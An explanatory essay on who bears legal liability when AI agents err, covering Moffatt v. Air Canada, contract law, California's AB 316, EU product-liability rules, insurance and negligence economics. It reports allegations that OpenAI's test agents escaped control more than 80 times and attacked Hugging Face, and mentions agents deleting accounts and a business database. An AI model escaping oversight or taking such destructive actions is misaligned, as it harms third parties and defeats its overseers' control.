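The best-known case about a company's responsibility for its software's statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of buying the ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after the trip.

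To win, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that its statement was misleading, that it had made the statement negligently, that he had reasonably relied on it, and that he suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

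The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, cautions that it is a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also made the case easy to decide, because it didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked or supply the contract terms it wanted to rely on. A company that could show its chatbot had given 3,000 correct answers in a row before release would have forced the tribunal to decide how much care is enough.

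An agent can also commit a company to a contract. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person knew of its actions or reviewed the terms. If the shop's agent offers a customer a $90 credit and she accepts, the shop can't refuse to honour it merely because no employee saw the offer. It may still have a defence if the offer was an obvious mistake and she knew it.

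Deciding who knew what is harder with an agent than with a fixed workflow. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that B2C2's software had made at about 250 times the market rate after a fault at Quoine's exchange. The court held that Quoine had no right to cancel the trades, as it had done. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what its programmer had known and believed, because the program did only what he had written. But no programmer writes an agent's steps, so a court would need another approach, such as asking what a reasonable customer would have thought of the offer.

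### Whether autonomy is an excuse

California's Assembly Bill 316, which has applied since January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was partly at fault. People also remain liable for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, an older rule that the bill leaves in place, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*. Unions supported the bill, while the technology association TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

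In the example, the shop could not defend itself by saying that the agent had decided to delete the account. It could argue that nobody had foreseen the deletion, but courts generally require only the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. No tester can list the millions of courses a run might take, but anyone can foresee that an agent with a tool for deleting accounts may delete the wrong one.

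Foreseeability is also central to California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

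The state has yet to prove its allegations. The 80 incidents are also weaker evidence of foreseeability than they seem, because OpenAI could have foreseen the July attack only from those it already knew about.

OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that OpenAI has since published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and built a framework for identifying such behaviour, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). If every laboratory has the problem, OpenAI may have been no more careless than its rivals, but it is also harder to call the attack a surprise. Following common practice isn't always a defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges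 lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although few tug owners supplied radios at the time.

A ruling might not settle much about negligence, because California is suing under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. According to Xinhua, the state wants court orders, penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, the return of improperly obtained money, and the surrender of profits. None of this would compensate Hugging Face. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said at a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," as Wells (2026) reports in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*.

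### What the European rules cover

In the EU, people harmed by a defective agent can in some cases claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends this no-fault liability to software, including AI systems that run in the cloud, and treats the developer as a manufacturer. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Germany's new law took effect that day, as Hesse (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. An EU directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so Austrian customers must rely mainly on the old law until parliament acts.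 The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after the deadline.

The directive covers fewer losses than its broad definition of a product suggests:

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refunds the wrong item | No | The loss is purely financial |
| It deletes family photos that have no copy | Yes | The data was private |
| It deletes them, but the shop restores them free of charge | Usually not | The customer has no material loss |
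| It deletes pictures a photographer also uses for work | No | The data had a professional use |
| It leaks the customer's address | No | Data-protection law applies instead |
| It deletes the shop's own database | No | Only natural persons can claim |

An incident like the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database would therefore fall outside the directive if the data was for business. Most mistakes by office agents probably would too, because they cost money or damage business records.

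To claim for the family photos, the customer would have to show that the agent was defective. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Nobody yet knows how courts will apply this to an agent that deletes one account in 10,000. The directive helps the customer prove a defect, because a court can order the company to disclose evidence, such as the agent's log, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The maker of a defective component is also liable, so she might be able to claim from the model provider if the fault lay in the model. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) adds that a company selling an agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer and can't use a contract clause to avoid liability to the victim.

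The EU's AI Act instead requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can monitor and stop them, and requires deployers to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Breaking these rules can lead to a fine. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). An agent that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness would normally count as high-risk, but the shop's refund agent would not.

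### Limits in contracts and insurance

The shop will probably have to bear much of what it pays to customers. Standard business terms for software, including ones that OpenAI and Anthropic have used, limit the supplier's liability to roughly what the customer paid in the previous year. If a model update causes mistakes in 1% of the shop's 365,000 requests a year, each costing the shop $90, it loses $328,500. If the shop buys the model directly for $6,100 a year, a cap of one year's fees would let it recover less than 2% of that loss, even if it proved that the provider was at fault. Because the cap rises with the fees, the shop could recover up to 37% under the most expensive arrangement in the earlier cost comparison, at $122,600 a year.

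Insurance may not fill the gap. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to general liability policies. For some of its professional and directors' policies, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion that applies to any use of AI. Whether a business that relies on an agent is covered therefore depends on the wording of its policy. Some specialists do sell insurance against AI failures. Armilla, a company backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in 2025 that pays for losses when an AI system performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. Because this kind of policy requires an initial assessment, reliability tests may come to determine which agents a business can insure.

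People who bring their own agents can face similar limits. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase announced that it was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts, as Joshua Hong of Fortune (2026) reports in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*. According to ActuIA, the bank warned that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses. The German broker Scalable Capital instead lets customers use AI models to place trades, but customers must approve the trades, and the models can't withdraw money. These restrictions limit the possible loss, so it matters less who would pay for it.

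### Strict liability or negligence

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its agent causes even if it was careful. (Product liability is a limited form of this, because the victim still has to show a defect.) Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A US court expressed reasonable care as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). If a precaution costs *B* and would prevent a loss *L* that otherwise occurs with probability *P*, leaving it out is negligent when

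*B* < *PL*.

This comparison is like the one that determines when reviewing an agent's work is worth the cost. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in 0.1% of the shop's 365,000 yearly requests, and each mistake costs a customer $50, for a total of $18,250 a year. A check that costs $5,000 a year would prevent half of these losses, or $9,125. A second check, for $20,000 a year, would prevent the rest. Leaving out the first check would be negligent because it costs less than the losses it prevents, but leaving out the second would not be, because it costs more.

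Negligence and strict liability both give the shop a reason to buy only the first check. The remaining $9,125 in losses falls on the customers under negligence and on the shop under strict liability. A shop that doesn't pay for these losses may also use the agent for work where it does more harm than good.

A second argument for strict liability is that victims of an agent's mistake often can't prove carelessness, because the developer has the log and the provider has the training records, while the customer has only a screenshot. The recitals of the EU directive describe no-fault liability as the "sole means" of fairly dividing the risks of modern technology.

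The main argument for negligence is that strict liability could discourage companies from using agents that are safer than people. Suppose a company's employees make 100 mistakes in 10,000 requests, 60 of which a court would find careless, while an agent would make 70 mistakes in total. If the company must pay for every mistake by the agent but only for careless mistakes by employees, it pays for 70 mistakes if it uses the agent and 60 if it uses employees. For this reason, the legal scholar Ryan Abbott proposed in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) that automated systems that take over a person's job should fall under negligence once their makers can show that they are safer than a reasonable person. Making companies pay for every mistake by agents or employees would also remove this disincentive, but it would greatly extend liability for ordinary human error.

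European politicians are having a similar argument. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules to make AI companies answer for harm as other manufacturers do (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has also called the Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

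But neither the AI Act nor the withdrawn directive is a substitute for what the Greens want. The AI Act doesn't compensate victims. The directive would have kept the requirement of fault rather than introduce strict liability, though it would have made fault easier to prove by giving victims access to evidence and letting courts presume a causal link.

The gap is probably widest for harm during testing. The product liability directive applies to products that a company has put on the market or into service, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental. The Dutch Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants new rules to cover testing and development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The case for strict liability is strongest here, because outsiders such as Hugging Face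 have no contract with the developer, get no benefit from the test and can't inspect its safeguards.

US law is less settled on whether software counts as a product. Florida's lawsuit over ChatGPT includes claims for both negligence and strict liability, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, so the state doesn't have to rely on only one theory.

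### What reliable agents would change

When an employee refunds the wrong item, a court can ask whether a careful employee would have done the same. For an agent, it could apply the same test or ask whether the company designed and tested the agent with care. The two tests can lead to opposite rulings. Suppose employees make a serious mistake in one request in 500 and the agent in one in 10,000, but the agent's few mistakes include deleting an account for no reason, which no careful employee would do. The company is liable for the deletion under the first test, even though its agent is 20 times more reliable than its employees, but it may not be liable under the second.

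Courts don't usually excuse people because of a good overall record. A driver who has had no accident in 30 years is still liable for running a red light. But the driver could have stopped at that light, whereas nobody at the shop decided to delete the account. The human decisions came earlier, when people chose the agent's tools, how many tests to run, and whether to repeat them after the model changed. As agents take over more individual decisions, negligence cases will probably focus on the earlier human ones.

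Under a negligence rule, test records would become important evidence. A company that claimed a failure rate below 0.1% after 30 successful runs would look careless, because supporting that claim takes about 3,000. Companies with good records could win more often, which would leave more victims without compensation. One court's finding about a widely used agent could also affect thousands of similar claims, because every copy of that version would have the same fault.

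If agents become clearly more reliable than people, refusing to use one could be negligent. The tugboat owners lost because a radio was cheap and available and would probably have saved the barges, and a court could reason similarly about a hospital that has no agent checking prescriptions for dangerous combinations. Abbott expects that courts will eventually judge people by what a computer would have done. A court would need evidence about the particular job, because a high benchmark score wouldn't show that an agent reduces errors in that hospital, especially if it introduces new kinds of mistake. Courts tend to judge doctors by accepted medical practice, so a duty to use agents would probably arise later in medicine than in shipping or retail.

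### The supervisor who takes the blame

Companies often keep a person in the process partly so that somebody is responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned that a person with little control over an automated system can take the blame when something goes wrong, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

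This description partly fits what happened after a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not the company. Vasquez later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had been looking at a phone, so there was some reason to blame her. But US accident investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture and poor oversight of its drivers, and the car's software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian in time.

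California's AB 316 doesn't prevent this, because a company can still argue that another person was at fault. The refund shop could blame the customer who pressed the confirmation button, or an outside contractor who approved the agent's work. Blaming its own employee would be less likely to succeed, because employers are generally liable for their employees' mistakes at work, though the employee might still lose their job.

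A court or an employer can check whether the supervision was real by asking what the person saw, how long they had, and whether they could refuse without penalty. An employee who has five seconds for each refund and sees only an order number can do little more than press a button. The AI Act's requirements of competence, training and authority address part of this, but a trained person with full authority will still miss rare failures. It would therefore help the shop to keep the results of any test in which it mixes known errors into its employees' work. If employees catch as few of these errors as Anthropic's testers did, their approval does little to show that the shop took reasonable care or to justify blaming them.
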